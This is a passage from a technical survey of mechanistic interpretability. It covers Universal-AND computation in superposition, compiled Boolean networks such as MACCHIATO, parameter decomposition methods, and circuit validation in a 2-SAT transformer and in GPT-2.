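The DNF networks computed a fixed list of clauses. Computing the AND of every pair of inputs in one hidden layer is more demanding. A layer that gives each pair its own neuron, ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1), needs 4,950 neurons for 100 inputs. Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, call this task Universal-AND and prove that far fewer neurons can be enough when only a few inputs are on at once. Newgas (2025), in *Compressed Computation*, trained networks on the task and found a different solution from the one in the proof.

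### What counts as computing an AND

The network passes m Boolean inputs, at most s of which are 1, through a hidden layer of d ReLU neurons. For every pair of inputs, some weighted sum of the neurons' activations plus a constant must be within ε of the pair's AND for every allowed combination of input values. This readout is linear, so all the nonlinearity must come from the d neurons.

The task is only meaningful for small ε. Without a hidden layer, ½x1 + ½x2 − ¼ gives −0.25, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.75 on the four rows of the truth table, so it is within 0.25 of AND on every row. No other weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant does better, because its outputs on 00 and 11 must have the same total as its outputs on 01 and 10. These totals differ by 1 for AND, so the error on some row is at least 0.25, and by 2 for XOR, so the error on some row is at least 0.5.

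With a threshold after the readout, AND needs no hidden neurons. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *The Ball and the Box*, show that this works even when the inputs themselves are in superposition. They store m features as random directions in one vector, and a separate threshold unit reads the AND of each pair directly from it. If k features are active and log k is negligible next to log m, all the ANDs are very likely to be correct once the vector has more than about 8k·log m dimensions, or 2k·log m with the best cutoff. The theorems cover only gates that a single thresholded neuron can compute, so they don't apply to XOR.

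Hänni and colleagues require a small numerical error because later layers may need to use the result. If a threshold can only just separate the 1s from the 0s, the two groups may lie arbitrarily close together. They prove that the AND of two such features can remain inseparable even after another MLP layer.

### A layer of random subsets

Hänni and colleagues connect each input to each neuron with probability p. A connection has weight 1, all other weights are 0, and every bias is −1, so a neuron fires when at least two of its connected inputs are on. To read x1 AND x2, the readout averages the neurons connected to both.

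Suppose x1, x5 and x9 are on. The neurons connected to both x1 and x5 output 1, or 2 if they are also connected to x9, so the reading for x1 AND x5 is slightly above 1. The neurons connected to both x1 and x2 receive 1 from x1, which the bias cancels, so they output 0 unless they are also connected to x5 or x9. The reading for x1 AND x2 is therefore slightly above 0.

These extra connections cause the interference. With exactly s inputs on, the average readings over all random layers are:

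- **Both inputs of the pair on:** 1 + p(s − 2)
- **One on:** p(s − 1)
- **Neither on:** about p²s(s − 1)/2 when ps is small

The errors are therefore small as long as few inputs are on and each neuron is connected to few inputs. But p can't be arbitrarily small, because each pair is connected to only about dp² neurons. Hänni and colleagues choose p = log²m/√d, which gives each pair log⁴m neurons on average. Their proof requires a width on the order of log⁸m/ε². For large m, this grows far more slowly than the number of pairs.

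The bound is smaller than the number of pairs only when there are many inputs. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, calculate that log⁸m is about 25 billion for a million inputs, using base-2 logarithms. With natural logarithms, ε = 1 and all unstated constants set to 1, the bound drops below the number of pairs at about 10,000 inputs. For 100 inputs, it is about 200,000 neurons, or 40 times the number of pairs.

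Hänni and colleagues also extend the construction to inputs in superposition, where the width grows roughly as √m. To compute circuits with many layers, they alternate AND layers with layers that correct the accumulated error.

### Why the lower bound does not apply

Adler and Shavit (2024) prove in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* that computing m' pairwise ANDs takes at least on the order of √(m'·log m') neurons. For all pairs of m inputs, this is more than m neurons, which seems to contradict Hänni and colleagues' result that a power of log m is enough.

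The bound applies to a single architecture that must be able to compute any ordered list of m' ANDs, depending on how its parameters are set. For example, three inputs have three pairwise ANDs, which can be listed in six orders. The parameters must distinguish these six cases, which takes at least log₂6 ≈ 2.6 bits. Longer lists require on the order of m'·log m' bits. A network made of a few square d × d layers, with a fixed number of bits per weight, can store that many bits only if d² is at least on the order of m'·log m'.

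In Universal-AND, the list of ANDs to compute is always the same, every pair, so the parameters don't have to encode which list to compute. Shi and colleagues identify this as a key difference between the two results. The width d also doesn't include the size of the readout, which has ten million weights in Newgas's main network, compared with 100,000 in the first layer.

Adler and Shavit also give a construction with about √m'·log m' neurons. It is exact when at most two inputs are on, and another such layer can use its output. If an input takes part in few ANDs, they assign a random set of neurons to each AND, as in the codes that Adler and colleagues later found in trained DNF networks. If it takes part in many, they assign the set to the input and reuse it for all its pairs, as Hänni and colleagues do. They switch methods at m'^(1/4) ANDs per input, which is about 8 for the 4,950 pairs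 of 100 inputs. Each input in Universal-AND is in 99 pairs, so the theory gives a reason to look for codes assigned to inputs.

### The circuit that training finds

Newgas used m = 100 inputs and d = 1,000 hidden neurons, with exactly s = 3 inputs on in each example. Because the inputs are not in superposition, Newgas calls the task compressed computation, meaning that the network computes more nonlinear functions than it has neurons.

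When three inputs are on, three pairs have both inputs on, 291 have one on and 4,656 have neither. A network could get a low average error by always outputting 0, so Newgas weighted the loss to make the three kinds of pair count equally. Newgas also used weight decay in training.

The 100 input weights of each neuron settled near two values, one positive and one negative, in no apparent pattern. Newgas gives representative values of u = 0.1 for the positive weights and l = −0.25 for the negative ones, with a proportion p = 0.75 of the weights at u. The mean weight is therefore close to zero, at 0.75 · 0.1 − 0.25 · 0.25 = 0.0125. Every neuron responds to every input, unlike in the sparse construction.

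For any given pair, the weights on its two inputs sort the neurons into four classes:

| Class | Weight on x1 | Weight on x2 | Share of neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | 0.1 | p² = 56.25% |
| B1 | 0.1 | −0.25 | p(1 − p) = 18.75% |
| B2 | −0.25 | 0.1 | p(1 − p) = 18.75% |
| C | −0.25 | −0.25 | (1 − p)² = 6.25% |

The paper prints p(1 − p) for class C as well, but this must be a mistake because the shares would then add up to 112.5%.

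Newgas first ignores the other active inputs and sets the bias to b = 0.05. On the input 01, a B1 neuron then receives −0.25 + 0.05 = −0.2 and outputs 0, while a B2 neuron receives 0.1 + 0.05 and outputs 0.15. The other values follow in the same way, and two combinations of the classes give AND and XOR:

| x1, x2 | A | B1 | B2 | C | 4(A + C − B1 − B2) | (20/3)(B1 + B2) − (40/3)C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
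| 0, 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 | 2/3 − 2/3 = 0 |
| 0, 1 | 0.15 | 0 | 0.15 | 0 | 4(0.15 − 0.15) = 0 | (20/3) · 0.15 = 1 |
| 1, 0 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 | 4(0.15 − 0.15) = 0 | (20/3) · 0.15 = 1 |
| 1, 1 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 · 0.25 = 1 | 0 |

A stands for the average activation of the network's class A neurons, and likewise for the other classes. The trained readout weights closely matched the AND combination. Class C neurons had larger weights than class A neurons because the same total is split among fewer neurons.

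A neuron's class depends on the pair. A neuron with 75 weights of 0.1 and 25 of −0.25 is in class A for 2,775 pairs, in class C for 300, and in B1 or B2 for the other 1,875. It therefore contributes to all 4,950 ANDs. Newgas found this design at almost every width tested, from 20 neurons to 10,000, with more noise in narrower networks. Even with more neurons than pairs, the network did not give each pair its own neuron.

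Newgas argues that such circuits undermine the common assumption that a circuit is a sparse subset of a network's connections. Deleting 100 of the 1,000 neurons at random would lower the reading for every true AND by about a tenth and leave almost all the thresholded answers unchanged. A search for subcircuits that preserve those answers would therefore find an enormous number of acceptable subsets, with no reason to prefer one over another.

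### Why the combination gives AND

When x1 is off, a neuron's weight on x1 has no effect. Class A then behaves like class B2, and class B1 like class C, so A + C − B1 − B2 is zero on average. It is also zero on average when x2 is off. Both results hold when other inputs are active, provided the weights on those inputs are unrelated to the weights on x1 and x2.

When both inputs are on, they add 0.2 to what a class A neuron receives, −0.5 to what a class C neuron receives, and −0.15 to what a B1 or B2 neuron receives. If the neurons were linear, the combination would still be zero, because 0.2 − 0.5 is twice −0.15. ReLU's nonlinearity at zero makes the combination positive. The readout measures this nonlinear effect, which appears only when both inputs of the pair are on.

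With s = 3, one other input is on when x1 and x2 are both on. This third input adds 0.1 to a neuron three quarters of the time and subtracts 0.25 otherwise. The class A average becomes 0.75 · 0.35 = 0.2625, and the other classes still give 0. Changing the multiplier from 4 to 1/0.2625 ≈ 3.81 brings the reading back to 1.

### Other gates from the same neurons

The four classes' responses to the four input rows are linearly independent, so every two-input truth table is a linear combination of them. For example, OR is 4A + (8/3)(B1 + B2) − (28/3)C, and the input x1 is 4A + (8/3)B1 − 4B2 − (8/3)C. The paper's version of the x1 formula swaps B1 and B2, so it gives x2 instead.

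The hidden layer is therefore not specific to AND. Training on AND determined the readout, but one could fit a readout for XOR to the same activations. With three inputs, the neurons fall into eight classes, which can in principle produce any three-input truth table, though the error rises quickly.

If every neuron had equally noisy activations, the variance of the XOR reading would be about seven times that of the AND reading. Most of the XOR variance would come from the weight of 40/3 on class C, which has only about 62 neurons. XOR also needs larger readout weights than x1 alone. Newgas therefore expects a classifier trained on the activations with a penalty on large weights to favour x1 over XOR. This prediction is relevant to reports of XOR directions in language models.

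### Comparing the noise of the two designs

Newgas also tries to explain why training prefers the dense circuit to the sparse construction. The other active inputs add a random amount to each neuron, with variance (u − l)²·s·p(1 − p). Averaging over many neurons reduces this noise:

- **Sparse construction:** The readout for a pair averages only the dp² neurons connected to both inputs. The variance is on the order of s/(dp), which is s/(√d·log²m) for the chosen p.
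- **Learned circuit:** Every neuron contributes. But more active inputs blur the differences between the classes, so the readout weights have to grow in proportion to √s. This adds a factor of s, and the variance is on the order of s²/d.

The dense circuit should therefore be less noisy when s is below about √d/log²m.

Newgas's main network does not meet this condition. With natural logarithms, √1000/(ln 100)² = 31.6/21.2 ≈ 1.5, but s is 3. The sparse construction would have p = 21.2/31.6 ≈ 0.67, so each neuron would connect to about two thirds of the inputs. Base-2 logarithms give p ≈ 1.40, which is too large to be a probability. The theory leaves out constant factors, so it can't be used to tell which design is better at this size.

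A direct calculation can. The table gives the average reading for 1,000 neurons and three active inputs, with the typical deviation caused by the random weights. The last column uses Newgas's representative values and the multiplier 3.81:

| Pair | Target | Sparse, p = 0.67 | Sparse, p = 0.1 | Learned values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither on | 0 | 1.05 ± 0.04 | 0.03 ± 0.05 | 0 ± 0.11 |
| One on | 0 | 1.34 ± 0.03 | 0.20 ± 0.13 | 0 ± 0.06 |
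| Both on | 1 | 1.67 ± 0.02 | 1.10 ± 0.09 | 1 ± 0.02 |

At p = 0.67, the sparse readings rise almost linearly with the number of inputs that are on. Even the best rescaling leaves an error of about 0.24, barely better than the 0.25 possible without a hidden layer. At p = 0.1, the sparse construction works, although each pair has only about ten neurons.

The learned values are more accurate when one or both inputs are on, and less accurate when neither is. If the three cases count equally, as in Newgas's loss, their mean squared error is about a fifth of the sparse construction's at p = 0.1. This supports Newgas's conclusion for this network, though for a different reason from the asymptotic argument. The dense circuit's advantage depends partly on weighting the cases equally. If every pair counted equally instead, the sparse construction would have the lower error, but always answering 0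 would have a lower error than either.

Weight decay may also favour the dense circuit. It penalises squared weights, so ten weights of 0.1 incur a tenth of the penalty of one weight of 1. Newgas suggests this as another reason the network spreads each computation widely, but does not measure how much it contributes.

### More active inputs

The two-valued circuit depends on sparse inputs. With 100 inputs, training began to tend toward simpler solutions once ten were active, particularly in networks with no more neurons than inputs. Newgas estimates that going from three active inputs to ten raises the variance of the dense circuit's readings elevenfold.

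In one of these solutions, the output for each pair is roughly 0.4(x1 + x2), which is only a weighted sum of the inputs. It gives 0, 0.4 and 0.8 when neither, one or both inputs are on. For a sum a(x1 + x2), the squared error over the three equally weighted cases is a² + (1 − 2a)², which is smallest at a = 0.4. A cutoff at 0.6 would still turn these outputs into the correct bits, so someone who checked only thresholded answers might not notice that the network had stopped computing AND.

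In the other solution, the first layer keeps its initial random weights and only the readout changes during training. Newgas did not determine which conditions lead to each solution.

### How much of the mechanism is learned

To see what training contributes to the hidden layer, Newgas froze the first layer at random values and trained only the readout. The readout weights formed a similar pattern: neurons again counted for or against an AND depending on their weights on the two inputs. Training the first layer as well produced the two-valued weights but reduced the loss only by a constant factor.

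Hänni and colleagues had already proved a result of this kind for networks with normally distributed first-layer weights and zero biases. To read the AND of two inputs, they add the activations of neurons whose weights on those inputs have the same sign, subtract the activations of neurons whose weights have opposite signs, and rescale the total. With high probability, a width of order 1/ε², up to logarithmic factors, is enough to read every AND with error at most ε.

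In Newgas's terms, that readout is A + C − B1 − B2, with the classes defined by sign. It works for the same reason, since the cancellation needs only random weights and the remainder needs only a nonlinear function. Most of the hidden layer's ability to support AND is therefore present before training, and training then makes the readings less noisy. Newgas accepts this interpretation and expects the clean two-valued weights to be unusual outside toy models.

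Comparing each weight's starting and final values would help show what training does to the layer. If weights that start high usually end at u and the others at l, training has mainly sharpened a random layer. If not, it has reorganised the layer, even though the result still looks random.

Hänni and colleagues warn that researchers may be able to read a feature from a network that never uses it. Newgas's readout uses all the ANDs because the loss requires them, but in a larger network, the same kind of hidden layer could make thousands of ANDs readable while later layers used none of them. Shi and colleagues conclude that only evidence about the network's downstream behaviour can show that it relies on a feature.

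### A related network with a sparse code

Training does not always produce a dense circuit when functions outnumber neurons. An earlier toy model appeared to compute the ReLU of 100 inputs with 50 neurons. In *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2025) found that the model mixed its inputs through a path around the hidden layer. According to Shi and colleagues, the model lost its advantage without this mixing.

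*Compressed Computation under L⁴ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition* describes a version without that path. The network computed only half of the functions when trained on squared error, but computed all 100 about equally well when trained on the fourth power of the error, which penalises large errors more heavily. Each input had weights of about 0.34 into five to seven neurons and about −0.02 into the others.

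These weights also cluster around two values, but one is almost zero, so the network looks more like the construction of Hänni and colleagues than like Newgas's circuit. The two experiments differ in task, loss and width, so they do not show which of these makes a code sparse. The exact assignment of inputs to neurons mattered little here too. The best hand-designed code, with three adjustable numbers, had a loss 1.12 times that of the trained network.

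## Networks whose gates are known in advance

Unlike the trained networks discussed so far, the MLPs that Ghoukasian and Kratsios compile come with a known mechanism, because their training method, MACCHIATO, first infers a Boolean circuit and then builds the MLP from it.

### Finding the circuit

The method relies on Espresso, an established program for simplifying logic. Espresso takes a truth table in which some outputs may be blank and returns a short DNF formula that matches the filled-in entries. It can treat each blank as 0 or 1, whichever makes the formula shorter. Running it on the whole table soon becomes impractical as the number of inputs grows. In Ghoukasian and Kratsios's tests, one run took almost ten minutes with 23 inputs and 4,000 filled-in rows. Espresso did not finish within three hours on a 20-input table with every row filled in.

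MACCHIATO therefore works in stages, each of which uses at most K inputs:

1. Estimate the influence of each input, which is the share of rows on which flipping it changes the function. The estimate comes from pairs of training examples that differ only in that input.
2. Keep the K most influential inputs and group the examples by their values on those inputs.
3. Make a small truth table from the majority label of each group, leaving tied and empty groups blank.
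4. Run Espresso on this table to get a formula F.
5. Combine F with the current prediction by XOR, which flips the prediction wherever F is 1.
6. Repeat with a new target, which is 1 where the prediction is wrong and 0 where it is right.

The process stops when the training examples contain no more errors, when no input has any estimated influence, or after a fixed number of stages.

### A three-bit example

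Suppose the label is x3 XOR (x1 AND x2), the training data contains all eight rows, and K = 2. Flipping x3 always changes the label, so its influence is 1. Flipping x1 matters only when x2 is 1, so its influence is ½, and the same goes for x2. The method keeps x3 and, because it breaks ties in favour of the lower number, x1. Each combination of these two inputs covers two rows:

| x1, x3 | Labels for x2 = 0 and x2 = 1 | Entry in the small table |
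|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1, 1 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 0, 1 | blank |
| 1, 1 | 1, 0 | blank |

The blanks allow Espresso to return x3 instead of the longer (NOT x1 AND x3). Predicting x3 is wrong only on the two rows where x1 and x2 are both 1, so the new target is x1 AND x2. In the second stage, the method keeps x1 and x2, and Espresso returns x1 AND x2. The combined prediction, x3 XOR (x1 AND x2), is right on every row.

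The method fails on three-bit parity if K is still 2, which is another instance of the sparse-parity problem. Whichever two inputs it keeps, the third splits every group evenly, leaving the whole table blank. The implementation then uses a correction of 0, so the next stage repeats the same step.

### From gates to neurons

The second half of MACCHIATO replaces each gate with a small group of ReLU neurons. If s is the sum of a gate's r inputs, the groups are:

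- **AND:** ReLU(s − r + 1) − ReLU(s − r)
- **OR:** ReLU(s) − ReLU(s − 1)
- **XOR of two inputs:** ReLU(s) − 2·ReLU(s − 1), which is the counting network

The circuit from the example becomes a network with 17 neurons:

| Layer | Neurons | What the layer computes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | Each input and its negation |
| 2 | 4 | The clauses x3 and (x1 AND x2), with two neurons each |
| 3 | 4 | The OR of each stage's clauses, with two neurons each |
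| 4 | 2 | ReLU(s) and ReLU(s − 1), where s is the sum of the two stages' results |
| 5 | 1 | The label, ReLU(s) − 2·ReLU(s − 1), passed through a final ReLU |

For the input 111, both clauses are 1, so s is 2 and the output is 2 − 2 = 0, as it should be.

Ghoukasian and Kratsios use the term "certificate" for their record of which neurons implement which gate, along with the inputs and formula for each stage. They prove that the network and the circuit agree on every input of 0s and 1s. The certificate covers groups of neurons rather than single neurons because one neuron may not be enough to compute a gate. In layer 4, for example, ReLU(s) can be 0, 1 or 2 and yields XOR only in combination with its neighbour. The certificate does not show that the circuit is correct on rows missing from the training data.

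Even this network has 2^7 = 128 perfect subcircuits, because seven of its 16 hidden neurons have no effect on any row. Three are the negations, which have no outgoing connections because the circuit never uses them. The other four are the second neurons in each AND and OR group, which never turn on. Deleting any combination of these seven leaves every output unchanged, while deleting any of the other nine makes the output wrong on at least one row. A method that returned only the nine working neurons would describe the computation correctly, although the certificate also lists the four that never turn on. Anyone who uses a compiled network to grade a method has to allow for such idle neurons.

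### When the inferred circuit is accurate

Ghoukasian and Kratsios prove a bound on how often the circuit is wrong across the whole truth table. The main version has these conditions:

- The training inputs are uniformly random, and each stage uses a fresh batch of them.
- Every influence estimate is close to the true value.
- A clear gap separates the influences of the inputs that the method should keep from those of the others.
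- At every stage, the target depends only on the inputs that the method should keep, and there are at most S of them, where S is no larger than K.

With T examples and at most m stages, the error is then at most

C·√(m·(2^S + S·log(eB/S) + log(m/δ))/T),

where C is an unspecified constant. The bound fails with probability at most δ plus the chance that the influence estimates are off. The exponential term depends on S, not on the total number of inputs B.

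The last condition limits the theorem to functions of at most K inputs, because the target of the first stage is the function itself. A single stage could in principle learn any such function. The three-bit example does not qualify, because its function depends on three inputs and K is 2. It also lacks the required gap, since x1 and x2 tie. A more general version of the theorem drops the last condition, but adds to the bound the smallest error that any function of the selected inputs could achieve. In the example, that error is ¼ at the first stage. The theorem therefore gives little support for using several stages, even though they are the main reason to prefer MACCHIATO to Espresso.

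The experiments used ordinary samples and reused them at every stage. For each test, the researchers picked a few relevant inputs at random and filled in their truth table with coin flips. They compared the compiled network with ReLU MLPs of the same depth and width, trained with Adam, a widely used version of gradient descent. These are the average accuracies over 20 runs for eight of the 11 settings:

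| Inputs | Relevant inputs | K | Training examples | MACCHIATO | MLP trained with Adam |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 8 | 6 | 500 | 79.8% | 72.1% |
| 12 | 8 | 6 | 1,000 | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| 15 | 8 | 6 | 500 | 69.1% | 62.5% |
| 15 | 8 | 6 | 4,000 | 83.8% | 100.0% |
| 15 | 8 | 8 | 1,000 | 99.3% | 72.7% |
| 20 | 15 | 10 | 32,768 | 60.6% | 57.7% |
| 20 | 8 | 6 | All 1,048,576 | 91.8% | 100.0% |
| 23 | 8 | 6 | 4,000 | 60.7% | 93.2% |

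MACCHIATO did better than the MLPs with very few examples, and by far its largest win came when K equalled the number of relevant inputs. That win depends on information the MLP did not have, because the experimenters knew that eight inputs were relevant when they set K to 8. With K = 6, the method fell short even when it saw the entire table. The MLPs were also trained without weight decay and with one fixed learning rate, so better tuning might narrow the gap where MACCHIATO won.

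The result with 23 inputs is poor because the sample contains too few pairs of examples that differ only in a given input. A random sample of T examples with B inputs contains about T²/2^(B+1) such pairs for each input. With 4,000 examples, that is about one pair per input when there are 23 inputs, far too few to estimate an influence, and about 244 when there are 15.

### How often trained neurons take two values

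Every gate in a circuit outputs 0 or 1. The researchers behind *Certifiable Boolean Reasoning Is Universal* used this property to test ordinary ReLU MLPs, which they trained on the complete truth tables of many formulas. They recorded each hidden neuron's value on every row and applied two tests:

- **Strict:** After rounding to six decimal places, the neuron has at most two different values.
- **Tolerant:** The researchers split the neuron's sorted values into a lower and an upper half and find the median of each. Every value must be within 0.001 of one of these medians.

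Depending on their size, the MLPs reproduced the full truth table for 98.7% to 99.9% of the formulas. But only about 11% of the neurons in the first hidden layer passed the tolerant test, and the average over all hidden layers was about 20% on either test. For comparison, the researchers trained a model that learns which of the 16 two-input gates to use for each unit. Each of its units takes only two values by design, and it reproduced 97.1% of the truth tables.

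The tests cannot support the researchers' view that the low shares are a reason to doubt that MLPs reason logically. In the compiled network above, ReLU(s) is part of a known XOR gate, but it takes three values and fails both tests. A neuron that never turns on computes nothing and still passes. Random weights would also produce low shares. The paper proves that a ReLU neuron with B inputs, random weights and no bias takes more than two values with probability at least 1 − (B + 2)/2^B, which is 98.8% for ten inputs.

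The tolerant test, as described, rejects even some perfect gates. The neuron ReLU(x1 + x2 + x3 − 2) computes a three-input AND, so it outputs 0 on seven rows of the truth table and 1 on the eighth. Both medians are 0, and the output of 1 is too far from both to pass.

The researchers also checked which gate each neuron resembles. They converted each neuron's value to 1 if it was at least as high as its value on the all-zero input, and to 0 otherwise. Between 46% and 48% of first-layer neurons then exactly matched a single input, its negation or a two-input gate. Across all hidden layers, 55% to 57% of neurons matched a gate applied to two neurons of the previous layer. The researchers warn that most of the exact matches are with the constant gate TRUE, which is always 1.

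The choice of threshold probably explains much of this. A ReLU neuron's output is never negative, so if it is zero on the all-zero input, the output on every other input is at least as high and the neuron counts as TRUE. This rule labels even the AND neuron ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1) as TRUE, whereas counting a neuron as 1 only when its output is above zero would identify it correctly. The reported matches are therefore weak evidence of how many neurons in a trained MLP compute useful gates.

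### Splitting the weights into parts

These diagnostics examine one neuron at a time, but a mechanism can use several neurons and share them with other mechanisms. Parameter decomposition looks for mechanisms in the weights instead, as unruly abstractions planned to do for the edge variants that activation swaps could not separate. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, set three requirements for the parts:

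- **Faithfulness:** The parts add up to the network's original weights.
- **Minimality:** The network needs as few parts as possible on any one input.
- **Simplicity:** Each part involves as few layers and directions as possible.

Attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD) uses gradients to estimate how much each part of the decomposition matters on an input. It keeps the k parts with the highest scores and trains them to reproduce the network's output. The researcher has to choose k.

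*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (SPD; Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) removed that choice. In SPD, each part computes one weighted sum of a layer's inputs and adds it to the layer's output along one direction. A small auxiliary network predicts the part's importance g on each input, from 0 to 1. SPD then multiplies the part by a random number between g and 1. Training penalises both changes in the output and high values of g. If g is 0, removing any fraction of the part, together with other unneeded parts, should not affect the output.

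Both groups tested their methods on toy models with real-valued inputs instead of Boolean ones. One model stores five features in two numbers, much like the three arrows in the plane described earlier. Each feature has its own column in the weight matrix, and Braun and colleagues call these columns "reasonable candidates" for the true mechanisms. Both methods found parts that point almost exactly along the columns, though APD's were up to a tenth too small. This is encouraging, but the columns are only a plausible answer, because the researchers worked them out from the trained weights and did not build the network from them.

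### A dispute over one weight matrix

The two methods gave different results on another toy model, the network with 50 neurons and 100 inputs that Bhagat and colleagues later examined. Its task is to turn each input x into x + ReLU(x). Both methods divided the weights entering the hidden layer into one part per input. For the weights leaving it, APD again found about one part per input, while SPD found 50 parts that were generally active together. Bushnaq and colleagues interpret these 50 parts as a single mechanism that passes on the entire hidden layer.

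Both papers list this model among those with known ground truth. Yet Bushnaq and colleagues, two of whom had led the APD study, write that they were originally unsure of the true mechanisms in the output weights. They now believe that SPD is right and that APD went wrong because of a poor choice of k. Their evidence is that SPD's parts match the network's computations more closely than APD's and shrink less.

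That evidence favours SPD, but only indirectly. SPD's result also depends on how strongly training penalises importance. When Bushnaq and colleagues set the penalty too high, the output weights split into roughly one part per input, as in APD. They have a good reason to reject that result, because it reproduces the network's output poorly. But they also judge the penalty by whether it splits the input weights into one part per input, which is the result they expected.

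The researchers know what function this network should compute, but not how the network computes it. The mechanism they proposed in the output weights was a conjecture when they ran the first test, and it was still a conjecture when they changed their minds. A compiled network could show which method recovers a mechanism deliberately built into it, but it would not settle how this trained network works.

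Vigouroux and Sharkey (2026), in *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, studied the same toy model with a method that decomposes only the weights used for selected inputs. They chose three inputs and found exactly three parts in the weights into the hidden layer, in about 500 training steps instead of 2,500. They describe this as recovering the ground truth, but they compared their result with a decomposition of the full model. The experiment therefore shows that the two methods agree, though both could be wrong in the same way.

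### Applying the criteria to XOR

The two hand-built XOR networks offer a simple Boolean check that needs no training. In each, four weights connect the two inputs to the two hidden neurons. There are at least three natural ways to split those weights into parts that SPD allows. The table shows how many parts the network needs on the inputs 00, 01, 10 and 11, if the unneeded ones have to be removable in any amount:

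| Split | Detector network | Counting network |
|---|---|---|
| One part for all four weights | 0, 1, 1, 0 | 0, 1, 1, 1 |
| One part per input | 0, 1, 1, 2 | 0, 1, 1, 2 |
| One part per hidden neuron | 0, 1, 1, 0 | 0, 1, 1, 2 |

Splitting the detector network by neuron matches its logic, but is no more minimal than using a single part for everything, because both need a total of two parts, summed over the four inputs. In the counting network, a single part that combines the count and the AND is more minimal than the split by neuron. One part can combine them because the two neurons have the same input weights and differ only in their biases, which APD and SPD leave out of the decomposition and treat as always present.

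The same thing happens with MACCHIATO's gates. A two-input AND group and a two-input OR group have identical weights and differ only in their biases. A decomposition could return the same part for both, and the gates would then differ only in the inputs for which that part is needed. These examples show that the parts found by parameter decomposition need not correspond to gates. That is not necessarily a failure, since a part that feeds two gates may be a sensible unit of description, but a researcher has to decide before the test what would count as a correct answer.

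### From compiled networks to trained ones

Failure on a compiled network is strong evidence against a method if the method could have expressed the right answer. A search that assigns one gate to each neuron, for example, could never describe the XOR group.

Success is weaker evidence, because compiled networks are unusually tidy. In the three-bit example, the weights apart from biases are whole numbers between −2 and 2, most possible connections are absent, and each gate has its own neurons. A method could find the gates just by grouping neurons that share connections, but it would fail on Adler and colleagues' DNF networks and on Newgas's network, where gates share neurons.

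Researchers can make the test harder while keeping the mechanism known. They can reorder, rescale or split neurons without changing the function. If a method's answer changes as a result, it depends on arbitrary details of the layout. They can also start from a design in which the gates share neurons, such as the random layer of Hänni and colleagues. This design is closer to what training produces, though Newgas's network still learned a different one.

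Further training would make a compiled network even more like an ordinary one. Ghoukasian and Kratsios suggest using their networks as a starting point for gradient descent, although this can invalidate the certificate. A researcher could save the network at regular intervals and test whether interventions still have the effects the original gates predict, such as whether forcing the x1 AND x2 group to 1 flips the output. The original gates remain a tested hypothesis about the network as long as these predictions hold. If they fail, the researcher knows only the target function and has to work out the new mechanism as in any other trained network.

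## The same questions tested in transformers

A transformer, the kind of network behind large language models, reads text as a series of tokens (words or parts of words). Each layer usually has several attention heads, which copy information from one position in the text to another, and an MLP block. Every head and block reads from a shared set of numbers, called the residual stream, and adds its output to that stream, so any component can affect every later one. GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019, has 144 heads, 12 MLP blocks and 32,491 connections between components. Méloux and colleagues tried every subset of the 18 connections in an XOR network. This is impossible with GPT-2 small, so researchers have to rely on searches that try only some of the subsets.

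### A transformer trained on 2-SAT

One experiment falls between the toy MLPs and language models. In *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations*, Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2025) trained a two-layer transformer on 2-SAT, the problem of deciding whether any assignment of 0s and 1s makes a formula true. The formula is an AND of clauses, each an OR of two literals. For example, (x0 OR x1) AND (x1 OR NOT x2) is satisfiable because setting x1 to 1 makes both clauses true. The formulas in the experiment had ten clauses and up to five variables. A standard solver labelled two million of them, half satisfiable and half not, and 60% were used for training.

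Knowing the correct labels doesn't reveal how the network computes them. Palumbo and colleagues report that it solves 2-SAT by brute force, although fast algorithms exist. The first layer groups the tokens into clauses, and the second tests the formula against possible assignments of the five variables, of which there are only 32. The researchers worked out the first layer from its attention patterns, but these were not enough to explain the second, so they fitted decision trees to its behaviour.

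To validate such an account, they require two translations. One turns the network's activations into the algorithm's symbols, and the other turns symbols back into activations. The explanation then has to satisfy four axioms at every step, with errors on at most a small share ε of inputs:

| Axiom | What the researcher runs | What has to match |
|---|---|---|
| Prefix equivalence | Network and algorithm, both from the start to the same step | Their intermediate results, after translation |
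| Component equivalence | One step of the algorithm, starting from the network's translated state | The network's next state, after translation |
| Prefix replaceability | The algorithm up to some step, then the rest of the network | The network's usual answer |
| Component replaceability | The network with one step replaced by the algorithm's | The network's usual answer |

The prefix axioms are there because errors can accumulate across steps. Three steps that each fail on 2% of inputs could together fail on 6%. Palumbo and colleagues report that their account of the 2-SAT network satisfies the axioms. They criticise IIA for comparing only outputs, whereas the two equivalence axioms also compare intermediate states.

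The axioms do not guarantee a unique explanation, though. For example, an XOR network's hidden layer may have different activations on each of the four inputs. A lookup table can then translate those activations into OR and NAND, or into x1 AND NOT x2 and x2 AND NOT x1, and another can translate the symbols back. Both algorithms satisfy all four axioms without error. IIA is stricter in one respect, because it can test pairs of values that no single input produces, such as an OR of 0 from the input 00 with a NAND of 0 from the input 11. Palumbo and colleagues describe the axioms as necessary but possibly not sufficient.

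### Several subcircuits for one task

Much of the evidence on language models comes from a task called indirect object identification. Given "When Anna and Tom left, Tom gave the keys to", the model should continue with "Anna". *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2026) searched GPT-2 for small subcircuits that can do this task when every other connection carries zeros. The method gives each connection a score and adjusts the scores by gradient descent to choose which connections to keep. The researchers then repeated the search with a penalty for reusing connections found in the first search.

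The two subcircuits Chen and colleagues found have 1,158 and 1,289 connections, and both always rank the right name above the wrong one. The subcircuits share 96 connections, or 4.1% of those that appear in either. Two random sets of these sizes would share only about 46, although Chen and colleagues consider the overlap close to chance. On eight other benchmarks, mostly tests of grammar, pairs of accurate subcircuits overlapped by 5.1% to 11.0%.

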